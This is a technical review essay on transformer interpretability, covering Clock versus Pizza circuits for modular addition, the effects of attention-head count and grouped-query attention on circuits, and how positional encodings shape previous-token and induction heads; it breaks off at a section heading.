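$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \text{sim}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and $S$ is a random sample of 100 combinations of inputs and candidate answers. The Pizza uses only the sum $E_a+E_b$, so a small change to either embedding has the same effect and the score is close to 1. The Clock multiplies the two embeddings, so the effect of changing each one depends on the other, and the two gradients usually differ.

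The other score, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. If $L_{i,j}$ is the logit that the network gives to the right answer for $i+j$, then

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\text{std}_i\,(L_{i,i+d})}{\text{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

The numerator is the average spread among pairs with the same difference $d$, and the denominator is the spread among all pairs. $q$ is 0 if the difference between the inputs fully determines the correct logit, and close to 1 if the difference has no influence.

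| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 99.37% | 0.17 | Pizza |
| Standard attention | 33.36% | 0.85 | Clock |

The opening of the fourth section of Zhong and colleagues' paper swaps the names Clock and Pizza, contradicting the paper's third section and these measurements. Zhong and colleagues generally count a distance irrelevance below about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza. They treat this score as the decisive sign of a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

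### Changing attention and width gradually

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between these two extremes. They introduced an attention rate $\alpha$ and replaced each head's attention matrix $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. At $\alpha=1$ the network has ordinary attention, and at $\alpha=0$ its attention is constant. They drew $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 1 for networks of width 128, then repeated the experiment with widths from 32 to 512. They kept only the runs that reached 100% validation accuracy.

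Networks with low attention rates became Pizzas and those with high rates became Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary in between. On a plot of attention rate against width, the boundary was almost a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks. The explanation in "The Clock and the Pizza" is that extra width makes the linear layers more powerful but helps attention less, because attention weights are still single numbers. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids that run a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another.

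Ordinary language models have a width but no adjustable attention rate. Zhong and colleagues extrapolated the boundary and trained networks with fully standard attention at width 1,024. After "several tries" they got one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, a Pizza by both scores. They do not give the number of tries, so the result shows that a wide network with standard attention can become a Pizza, but not how often.

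It also leaves open which part of the width matters. The networks always had four heads, each a quarter as wide as the residual stream, and an MLP four times as wide as the stream, so increasing the width enlarged the stream, the heads and the MLP together. Finding out which of them moves the boundary would require varying them separately.

The boundary also describes only a minority of the trained networks. Zhong and colleagues plotted only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, meaning that each of the first four principal components was close to a single wave. Among one-layer networks, 34.31% met this criterion, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of networks with two, three and four layers. The others learned embeddings that looked like lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

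*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, offers an explanation for the curves. When two principal components come from different frequencies, plotting one against the other gives a looping curve, even though each frequency has its own circle. 575-lab's shapeless blob had a similar cause. This explains the plots better than the percentages, because the circularity score checks each component separately, so two clean waves of different frequencies would pass. The networks that failed must have had components that were not clean waves, perhaps because they mixed several frequencies.

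Zhong and colleagues still found Clocks, Pizzas and a boundary between them when they replaced ReLU with a smoother function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the prompt. But in a simple network without attention, joining the two embeddings end to end before the MLP, instead of adding them, led to much higher distance irrelevance and fewer clean circles. The time of measurement can also matter, since in one standard-attention network a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually faded.

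### A Pizza with Clock-like logits

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle by trying every input, but did not fully explain how hundreds of neurons do it together. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, answered this for networks with constant attention. Each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle $\phi$, and its output points to an angle of $2\phi$. The neurons for one frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so their sum approximates an integral (with $k$ now standing for the angular frequency $w$):

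$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve. In the main network, the rectangles' total area differed from the true integral by only 3% to 5%.

When they fitted both formulas to the Pizza network's full set of logits, the Pizza formula had an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.86 and the Clock formula had 0.98, so by that test the network looked like a Clock. Zhong and colleagues had got the opposite result by isolating one circle at a time, with the Pizza formula explaining about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%.

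Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second frequency, exactly twice the main one, in most neurons. This frequency adds a term proportional to $-\cos(k(a-b))\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which helps the right answer most when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza algorithm fails. The total therefore depends much less on $a-b$ than the Pizza formula alone does. Across 151 seeds, the doubled frequency was the second strongest in about 84% of neurons.

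Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but found them unimportant, since removing them reduced accuracy only to 99.7%. The two results are compatible, because a term can reshape the logits without often changing which one is largest. Training settings may also have contributed to the difference, though nobody seems to have tested this. Zhong and colleagues suggested that weight decay shrinks the extra circles late in training, and they used a weight decay of 2. Yip and colleagues used 0.01 and trained for half as many epochs.

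### One strategy for both

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks and Pizzas carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, a number's remainders for those factors determine its remainder for the full modulus. For example, 91 is 7 times 13. The numbers below 91 that leave a remainder of 3 after division by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

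A coset is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. A neuron that responds as a wave can pick out a coset. With modulus 66, a wave that repeats 11 times takes exactly the same value at all multiples of 6. With modulus 67, which is prime, the same wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers, so its values at 0, 6 and 12 are still similar, but the match gradually gets worse at higher multiples. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of near-matches an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the output adds up the evidence from the different frequencies so that one candidate stands out.

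They model each first-layer neuron as a "simple neuron" whose input is one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, both with the same frequency. If the network picks $m$ frequencies at random and gives them equal weight, they estimate that the right answer will beat every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, when

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For a probability of one half and a $\delta$ of about 0.16, this simplifies to $m > \ln n$, or about 4.1 frequencies for modulus 59 and 4.7 for modulus 113. The main network of Nanda and colleagues, which had modulus 113, used five. The estimate relies on approximations and doesn't prove that training must arrive at this number, but the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm as McCracken and colleagues increased the modulus into the thousands.

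They trained networks over a wide grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds for each combination, and replaced the neurons with fitted waves. Simple waves worked well in the first layer of every architecture. In deeper layers of transformers, they also had to include terms in $a+b$. With modulus 66, networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which is consistent with the theorem.

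Under this account, Clocks and Pizzas still differ, like two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures, and the features can be "computed by very different pizza or clock circuits". The account unifies them by leaving out how the network combines the two inputs, the step that Zhong and colleagues were studying.

In the same experiments, a one-layer MLP that receives each number as a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a single 1) learns every available frequency, 29 for modulus 59. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

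### The geometry of the first layer

Much of the same team made a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), arguing that the two kinds of network do not even differ in their circuits. They group all the first-layer MLP neurons that share a frequency and look at the shape formed by the neurons' pre-ReLU inputs over every pair $(a,b)$.

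If these are simple neurons, the shape depends on their phases, the values of $a$ and $b$ at which each wave peaks. When the two phases of every neuron match, two coordinates describe the whole group:

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb)$$

These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc. When the phases are independent, the group needs four coordinates, $(\cos wa, \sin wa, \cos wb, \sin wb)$, which form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither shape is the circle one would expect if attention had already added the angles.

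They then downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues released as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In each network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance within a frequency group, and the group formed a disc. Only a network that concatenated its embeddings gave a torus. This evidence is direct because it comes from the original weights.

They also trained new networks (703 in total according to the main text, 703 of each architecture according to an appendix) and recorded where each neuron was most active. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, networks with constant and standard attention differed by 0.02 to 0.03, while every comparison with the end-to-end network gave at least 0.17. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

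The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also computed the two scores from the 2023 paper. The networks overlapped on both, but gradient symmetricity separated constant from standard attention by 0.775, a difference they label very strong in their own table. They also found that a few neurons in the standard-attention networks respond to $a+b$ directly, and suggest that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity, which constant attention cannot do. This is a smaller role than attention has in the Clock account.

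The new networks also differ from the old ones in training and width. Zhong and colleagues used AdamW with a weight decay of 2, all the training data in each step and 512 MLP neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Adam with a much smaller weight penalty, batches of 59 examples and 1,024 neurons. If Zhong and colleagues are right about the linear layers, a larger MLP might itself favour the Pizza. The constant-attention and standard-attention networks also differed in learning rate and weight penalty, as well as in attention. None of these differences affects the result for the two released networks.

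### What counts as the same algorithm

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different points in the network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the inputs to the MLP neurons, while the second-degree polynomials of Nanda and colleagues described the neurons' outputs, after ReLU. Because ReLU is not linear, a neuron that receives a sum of two waves can produce an output containing products of them. Nanda and colleagues had also attributed the multiplication to attention and the MLP together. A disc at the MLP's input is therefore strong evidence against a Clock in which attention does all the multiplication, but much weaker evidence against one in which the MLP finishes it.

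Whether the two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how detailed the description is. At the most general level, both combine a few frequencies to single out one answer, and the Chinese Remainder account covers both. The inputs to their first MLP layer also have nearly the same shape. But the two released networks fail on different sums when an experimenter removes all but one circle, and their logits respond differently to small changes in the embeddings. These differences matter for editing a network or predicting its failures, but not for predicting its accuracy.

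The order in which a researcher lists the numbers can hide an algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo 112, and the network approximately runs a Clock on the exponents. Its embeddings form clean waves when the numbers are sorted by exponent, but the embedding of any single number has no visible structure. Of the network's four frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56), three share a factor with 112 and so give exact cosets. This fits the preference that McCracken and colleagues found, although a single network is weak evidence.

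I would call the Clock and the Pizza two circuits for one general strategy, and they differ less than the 2023 paper suggested. Architecture does change the circuit here, but by degree, and any claim that a network "uses the Clock" needs to include the measurement it is based on.

### What a reader of the original paper needed to know

Someone rebuilding the network of Nanda and colleagues would not have switched to constant attention by accident, because their paper specifies the architecture. It also reports similar results for other depths, prime moduli and amounts of training data. The Pizza algorithm therefore reflects a limit on how far the finding generalizes, not an omitted setting.

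The reader could not tell which settings the algorithm depended on. A complete list gives width 128 the same prominence as modulus 113 and does not suggest that a much wider network might work differently. Only an experiment that varied the width could have revealed that, and nobody had yet published one. A list of settings is enough to copy the network exactly, but a researcher who changes a setting needs to know whether the change could alter the algorithm.

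Near the boundary, even a faithful copy of the setup may not reproduce the result. If some runs at width 1,024 produce the Pizza algorithm and others do not, the outcome depends on the seed or other random variation, and the most useful thing to report is how often each algorithm appears. Zhong and colleagues did not report this for their wide network.

Yip and colleagues mistakenly reverse the attention rates in their background section, assigning 0 to the standard transformer and 1 to constant attention. A reader who followed that description when using the 2023 code would train a Clock while expecting a Pizza, and couldn't detect the mistake from the model's 100% accuracy.

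## How the number and sharing of attention heads changes circuits

Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate and the width, but all their networks had four heads. Heads usually divide the width of the residual stream among them, so doubling their number at a fixed width gives a layer twice as many attention patterns but halves the length of each head's queries and keys.

An attention head applies the same matrices to all its inputs, so a task that requires processing the same text in two different ways needs two heads. These can be in the same layer or in successive layers, where the second head can use the first head's output.

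### One task, two routes

Adhikari's tiny IOI models show both arrangements. Each prompt contains three names, such as "John, Mary, Mary", and a final marker, and the right answer is the name that appears once. The residual stream is 8 numbers wide, so a single head has size 8 and two heads in the same layer have size 4 each.

A one-layer model with one head narrowed the answer down to the two names in the prompt but could not choose between them, giving each a probability of about 50%. A simple solution would be to add the first two names and subtract the third, which leaves "John" in this example. One head can't add "Mary" in one position and subtract it in another, because attention weights are never negative and the head's matrices treat a name the same way in every position.

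With two heads, accuracy rose to 100%. Adhikari split the model's output into the contributions of the two heads. The first head's contribution was closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the second head's was closest to the right name's direction minus the wrong one's. Together they strengthen the right name and cancel the wrong one. Part of the second head's output also lies along the sum, so the two heads' roles overlap somewhat.

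The attention patterns are harder to interpret. Adhikari reports that the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two names differs from it. In a one-layer model this can be true only on average, because the query comes from the final marker, which is the same in every prompt, so the third name cannot affect the ratio of the head's attention to the first and second names. The averages would be the same if the six names had a fixed ranking and the head attended to the last occurrence of the higher-ranked name in each prompt.

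The model with two layers and one head in each did about as well using a different mechanism. In its first layer, the position of the third name gathers information about the earlier names. In the second layer, the marker attends mainly to that position. Adhikari tested this by subtracting the first layer's output from different inputs to the second layer. Accuracy fell by about 100% when it was subtracted from the queries, 93% from the values, and 27% from the keys.

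Both models have two heads in total, so readers could not determine the circuit from a paper that reported only the total. The comparison is limited because the heads in the two-layer model are twice as large. Every training batch also contained all 60 possible prompts, so the accuracies do not show how either circuit would handle a new prompt.

Extra heads cannot always replace an extra layer. Induction with standard attention still needs two layers, and single-layer models failed the induction benchmark in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026).

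### Five lags with fewer than five heads

A model can also have enough layers but too few heads for the most readable solution. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) generated sequences in which each token depends on the token $k$ steps earlier. The lag $k$ stays the same within a sequence but changes between sequences, so the model has to work it out before predicting the next token.

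The circuit they describe has three layers. The first records how well each possible lag explains each token, the second collects these records from the whole sequence, and the third attends to the token at the best-supported lag.

Head count matters in the second layer. Neighbouring positions store their records in overlapping slots, so a head that averaged neighbours would mix up the evidence for different lags. In a model that D'Angelo and colleagues built by hand, each head avoids this by reading positions $K$ apart, where $K$ is the number of lags. With lags of 1, 2 and 3, and the current position at 10, one head reads positions 10, 7 and 4, another reads 9 and 6, and a third reads 8 and 5, so together they collect every record. With five lags and 128 tokens, a single such head would collect only about 25 of 123 records.

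D'Angelo and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on five lags. Predictions improved as they added heads to the second layer, up to five, and then levelled off. Models with one, two or three heads still had the same three stages, but the researchers could not interpret how the second layer combined the evidence. Anyone who rebuilt the five-head model with three heads would probably recover the outline of the circuit but be unable to explain the middle stage. The researchers also tried two-layer models, which failed with every combination of heads tested.

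In these experiments, every head kept queries and keys of length 32, so adding a head also added parameters. In Adhikari's one-layer models, adding a second head instead halved the size of the first. Changing the head count tests different things depending on what the researcher holds fixed, so a paper needs to report the head size too.

### Grouped-query attention

In many newer models "the number of heads" is really two numbers. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store can take up a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (2023) introduced, shrinks it by making several query heads share one key head and one value head. With $h$ query heads and $n_{\text{kv}}$ key-value heads, query head $i$ (counting from zero) computes

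$$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}, \qquad r = \frac{h}{n_{\text{kv}}}$$

where $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$ means $i/r$ rounded down. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads in each layer, so $r=6$. Query heads 0 to 5 share the first key-value head, and 6 to 11 share the second. If $r=1$, the formula describes ordinary multi-head attention. If all the query heads share a single key-value head, the design is called multi-query attention.

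In grouped-query attention, query heads in the same group can still attend to different positions because their queries differ, and each head has its own part of the output matrix. But they share the same values. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, a 2026 review, describes the design as "all but ubiquitous" in modern open-source models. GPT-2, the source of the original IOI circuit, does not use it.

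Sharing keys and values between attention heads might make circuits easier to study. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) lists having fewer keys and values to inspect as an advantage. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, makes the stronger claim that grouped-query attention concentrates a circuit in far fewer heads.

Venkatesh compared three Qwen2.5 models with three from Pythia, a family of open research models with ordinary multi-head attention. For each task, he ranked the heads by importance and zeroed them in order until performance fell by 80%. On IOI, this took two to five ablations in the Pythia models and one in every Qwen model. On induction, it took 22 in Pythia-1.4B and 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The gap was widest for factual recall, on prompts such as "The capital of France is". When he tested only facts that every model in a family completed correctly,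 it took 50 ablations in Pythia-1.4B and one in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### What one ablation removes

These counts are not comparable, because an ablation removes more from a Qwen model. Venkatesh zeroes values, and zeroing one shared value head removes the output of every query head in its group. His list of the most important IOI heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B shows this effect, since the top five, heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, all use the same key-value head.

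The table below converts his counts into query heads. The induction counts are given as ranges because some of the six ablations may have targeted the same key-value head. His description of the procedure does not mention removing duplicates.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B: heads ablated | Qwen2.5-1.5B: ablations | Qwen2.5-1.5B: query heads silenced | Pythia-6.9B: heads ablated | Qwen2.5-7B: ablations | Qwen2.5-7B: query heads silenced |
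|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Induction | 22 | 6 | 6 to 36 | 28 | 6 | 7 to 42 |
| Factual recall, shared facts | 50 | 1 | 6 | 93 | 1 | 7 |

After the conversion, the result on IOI reverses, with the larger Qwen models losing more query heads than the Pythia models before they fail. The comparison on induction is inconclusive. Only the gap in factual recall clearly remains.

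Counting key-value heads can still be useful, because a shared value head is a real component and someone who wants to switch off a behaviour may want a single place to do it. But that single place exists partly because the design makes six or seven query heads share each value head, so it does not show that training has packed the computation into fewer heads. A researcher could test this by silencing one query head at a time, zeroing its output just before the output matrix, or by removing Pythia heads in blocks of six.

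### The bottleneck in layer 0

The factual-recall result has a different problem, because the critical key-value head in the two larger Qwen models is in layer 0, the first layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted a transformer's layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial to its general performance. Zeroing half of layer 0's attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B might therefore damage everything the model does, not just recall. Zero ablation adds to that risk, since *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found it harsher than mean ablation.

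Venkatesh's controls ablated heads in other layers and did no harm, but they do not rule out the possibility that ablating layer-0 heads damages the model generally. A better control would measure how well the model predicts ordinary text after the same ablation. Xu (2026) did this in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* with a small model that had learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in its prompt. Removing four layer-0 heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15% but raised the loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82, indicating a circuit for the task. Removing all 16 heads in the layer damaged the model generally, cutting accuracy to 13% and raising the loss to 3.96.

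Venkatesh's paper is also inconsistent about factual recall. He writes that all three Qwen models need exactly one ablation, then that Qwen2.5-0.5B needs eight, while his table of results gives one. The difference matters because he claims that recall undergoes a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, collapsing into a single bottleneck. If the table is right, the number of ablations does not change, and the only remaining difference is a move from layer 4 to layer 0, in a comparison of three models.

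A second contradiction concerns the damage at layer 0, which was 97.2% for the 1.5B model and 92.8% for the 7B model. According to the text, these figures come from the loss of a single key-value head, but according to the table's caption, they come from the loss of every attention head in the layer.

Venkatesh also argues that Qwen's circuits are more stable, because the same heads matter whether he tests each model on all the facts it recalls or only those that every model in its family recalls. In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, the top head moves from layer 4 to layer 16. But the test also changed much more for Pythia-6.9B, since the shared set includes only 84 of the 357 facts it recalls, compared with 230 of the 330 that Qwen2.5-7B recalls.

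### Differences between the families

Even with comparable counts, comparing two model families could not isolate the effect of sharing. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. He also tested factual recall with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions to answer for Qwen. Another architectural difference is that Pythia runs a layer's attention and MLP in parallel, while in Qwen2.5 the MLP receives the attention's output, so a fault in layer 0's attention reaches layer 0's MLP only in Qwen.

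Other measurements suggest that Pythia's induction circuits are sometimes concentrated in fewer heads. Xu chose heads by their attention patterns and zeroed them as a group. Removing 3 of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B cut induction accuracy by 94%, and removing 8 of the 384 in Pythia 410M cut it by 97%. These results do not directly contradict the 22 ablations for Pythia-1.4B, because the models and the scoring differ. Xu counted how often the model's top prediction was right, and the intact Pythia 1B was right on only 81 of 2,000 prompts, or about 4%. The measure was also unstable, since removing larger random sets of heads from Pythia 1B left accuracy anywhere between 0.65% and 36%.

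Counting the ablations needed to disable a behavior can also confuse a computation spread across many heads with one that has backups. A model with many backups needs more ablations, even if only a few heads perform the computation when it is intact. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup name-mover heads compensate when the main ones are ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation in another language model, and Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads that could each support at least one strong induction head.

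A similar claim about another way of sharing has the same weakness. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token into a short vector and computes every head's values and most of its keys from that vector. All five of the induction heads they found were in layer 12. They suggest that sharing this vector concentrates induction heads in one layer, but they trained one model with one seed and had no ordinary model trained on the same data for comparison. Induction heads can also cluster without such sharing. In a GPT-2-style model that Xu examined, four of the five heads that met his threshold for induction were in layer 8.

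### A matched experiment

Venkatesh himself says that isolating the effect would take matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The models would have the same data, tokenizer, depth, width and number of query heads, and differ only in the number of key-value heads, say 12, 6, 2 and 1. Each version would need several seeds to show whether the designs differ more than retrained copies of the same design do. Sharing key-value heads also removes parameters, so a second comparison would need a wider MLP to make up for them. The experiment would ablate single query heads in every model, with random heads from the same layers and the loss on ordinary text as controls.

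A version that needs less compute could start from one trained model. *GQA* describes how to convert ordinary attention to grouped attention by averaging the key and value heads within each group. Researchers could convert a model whose circuits they already know, train it further and see which circuits remain. This would test how existing circuits adapt to sharing, but not which circuits form when a model has shared heads from the start.

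Nobody appears to have published the full experiment, but parts of it exist. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) varied the numbers of query heads and key-value heads separately in models of 1.2 billion parameters and measured the effect on loss, but not on circuits. Adding query heads lowered the loss more than adding the same number of key-value heads, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

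O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, trained models with ordinary, grouped-query, multi-query and latent attention on the same text, at four sizes from 128 million to 6.3 billion parameters. They measured how much the heads differed in what they attend to by comparing the matrices $W_Q W_K^\top$ that determine each head's attention scores. On this measure, 100% would mean that the heads were entirely unrelated. At 2.5 billion parameters, with 18 query heads, the results were 98.9% for ordinary attention, 95.4% for grouped-query attention with 6 key-value heads, and 86.2% for multi-query attention.

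Sharing therefore made the heads only moderately more alike. When O'Neill and colleagues subtracted what all the heads had in common, the multi-query score rose to 91.0%, compared with 94.0% for ordinary attention. They conclude that the heads compensate for identical keys with more varied queries. The result gives little support to the idea that sharing concentrates a layer's work in one or two heads, although a model could have 18 different heads and still rely on one of them for a particular task. The measure also leaves out the values, which are central to Venkatesh's explanation.

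They did not look for circuits. They report one result per design at each size, so differences between seeds remain unknown. They plan to release the trained models, which would let other researchers run the IOI, induction and factual-recall tests on matched models without pretraining their own.

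## How the encoding of position changes circuits

Designers can add information about token order at different points in the network. Their choice affects where an analyst can find that information and which induction circuits a model can form.

### Attending to the previous token under three schemes

GPT-2 has a learned vector $p_i$ for each of 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's embedding $e_i$ before the first layer. Leaving normalization aside, a first-layer head at position $i$ then gives position $j$ the score

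$$s_{ij} = \frac{\big(W_Q(e_i+p_i)\big)\cdot\big(W_K(e_j+p_j)\big)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

*Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) expands the query-key dot product into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. In the simplest previous-token head, the last term, $(W_Qp_i)\cdot(W_Kp_j)$, peaks at $j=i-1$ and outweighs the others. An analyst can check for this by multiplying the learned position vectors by the head's query and key matrices. The position vectors are also in the residual stream, where later layers can use them.

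The 2021 models of Elhage and colleagues add position immediately before computing queries and keys, in every layer, and leave it out of the values. If $h_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\big(W_Q(h_i+p_i)\big)\cdot\big(W_K(h_j+p_j)\big)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

In the first layer, this score has the same form as GPT-2's, but the value contains no $p_j$. A head can therefore use position to choose where to attend but cannot copy a position vector to another token. The position vectors here are sinusoidal, made of sines and cosines of the position at several frequencies. Moving back one token rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle, so the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can pick out the previous token anywhere in the text.

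Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, has no position vectors. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, show that, apart from the usual scaling, the score is

$$s_{ij} = (R^i q_i)\cdot(R^j k_j) = q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j$$

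where $R^i$ rotates pair $m$ by $i\,\theta^{-2(m-1)/d_{\text{head}}}$ radians and $\theta$ is usually 10,000. Only the distance $j-i$ affects the rotation. The fastest pair turns by one radian, about 57°, per token, and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that.

For example, suppose a head gives every token the same key, so that content plays no part. In the fastest-rotating pair, let the key be $(1, 0)$ and the query be the same vector turned back by one radian, $(0.54, -0.84)$. The score for a token $r$ places back is then $\cos(r-1)$, which is highest at $r=1$. In a head of size 64, the second pair turns by about 0.75 radians per token, so the same construction gives $\cos(0.75(r-1))$.

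| Tokens back | First pair | Second pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.21 | 0.75 |
| 26 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

RoPE rotates the first pair of dimensions by one radian per token. That pair alone barely distinguishes the previous token from the one seven places back, because their rotations differ by six radians, almost a full turn. Adding the second pair distinguishes those two tokens, but a third is needed to distinguish the previous token from the one 26 places back. Networks that do modular addition need several frequencies for the same reason. Since RoPE has no position matrix to inspect, an analyst has to look for heads with large queries and keys in the fastest-rotating pairs.

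### Two routes to an induction head

All three schemes allow the usual induction circuit, because each can produce a previous-token head, which only has to copy a token's identity to the next position.

Position vectors in the residual stream allow a second kind of induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" has nine tokens, counting the full stop. At position 9, a first-layer head attends to the earlier "cat" at position 2 and copies its position vector, $p_2$, into the stream. A second-layer head turns $p_2$ into a query for position 3 and attends to "sat". This circuit changes the induction head's query instead of its key and needs no previous-token head.

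| Scheme | Where position enters | Pointer route in two layers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Residual stream, before layer 0 | Possible | GPT-2 |
| Queries and keys only | Every attention layer | Not available | Elhage and colleagues |
| RoPE | Every attention layer | Not available | Singh and colleagues |

Under the last two schemes, a first-layer head has no position vector to copy. A deeper model might still copy positional information if early heads first wrote it into the residual stream, but that would take an extra layer.

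Singh and colleagues' 2024 models use RoPE. They have two attention-only layers, a width of 64 and eight heads per layer, and they learn to label an image from two labelled examples earlier in the sequence. Elhage and colleagues trained on ordinary text with a context of 2,048 tokens. Both groups found previous-token heads feeding induction heads. Their agreement supports the first route, but it does not show which route a model would learn if both were available, because neither kind of model could have used the second.

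The encoding also affects methods of analysis. Elhage and colleagues tested for matching heads by examining the eigenvalues of a head's combined query-key matrix. Under RoPE that matrix changes with the distance between tokens, which they describe as a distortion and avoided by using their own position encoding. Singh and colleagues worked with activations instead of weights, so they did not need a single matrix. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) raises the further complication that a RoPE head could in principle act as an induction head at odd key positions and a duplicate-token head at even ones.

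Olsson and colleagues' behavioural definition doesn't distinguish the two routes. In a model like GPT-2, a researcher would have to patch the head's queries and keys separately to find out which one it uses.

### How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

The main previous-token heads in GPT-2 small hardly changed when one researcher averaged the learned position vectors in groups of ten, which gave ten neighbouring positions identical vectors. The model could still copy a word from earlier in the prompt with over 99% confidence, and performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100. This suggests that the heads don't depend on matching each position vector with the one before it.

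The heads evidently had another source of precise order, probably the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Early heads that spread their attention over all the text so far receive a different mixture at each position, so their outputs contain information about position. The researcher then restored the learned vectors and stopped every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted head 11 in layer 4, the model's sharpest previous-token head.

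Some earlier heads attend to the previous token indirectly. In head 2 of layer 2, the raw scores rise towards later positions but dip at the current token. The mask removes the future positions, which would otherwise score highest, and leaves the previous token with the most attention. Head 11 in layer 4 combines the outputs of several of these rougher heads and gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. Averaging all the positional information in the stream, including what earlier heads had added, badly damaged head 2 in layer 2 but had little effect on head 11 in layer 4.

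The same researcher also redirected head 11's attention in a prompt where GPT-2 would normally copy "turtle", and doubled the head's output. The model's top prediction became "pirate", at 65%, while the probability of "turtle" fell from 99% to 26%. GPT-2's copying therefore depends at least partly on the first induction route, although the doubling exaggerates the head's usual influence and the test used only one prompt.

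"Learned absolute embeddings" is a correct description of GPT-2's architecture, but it wouldn't lead a reader to expect attention heads that use the causal mask to identify the previous token.

### How trained models use RoPE

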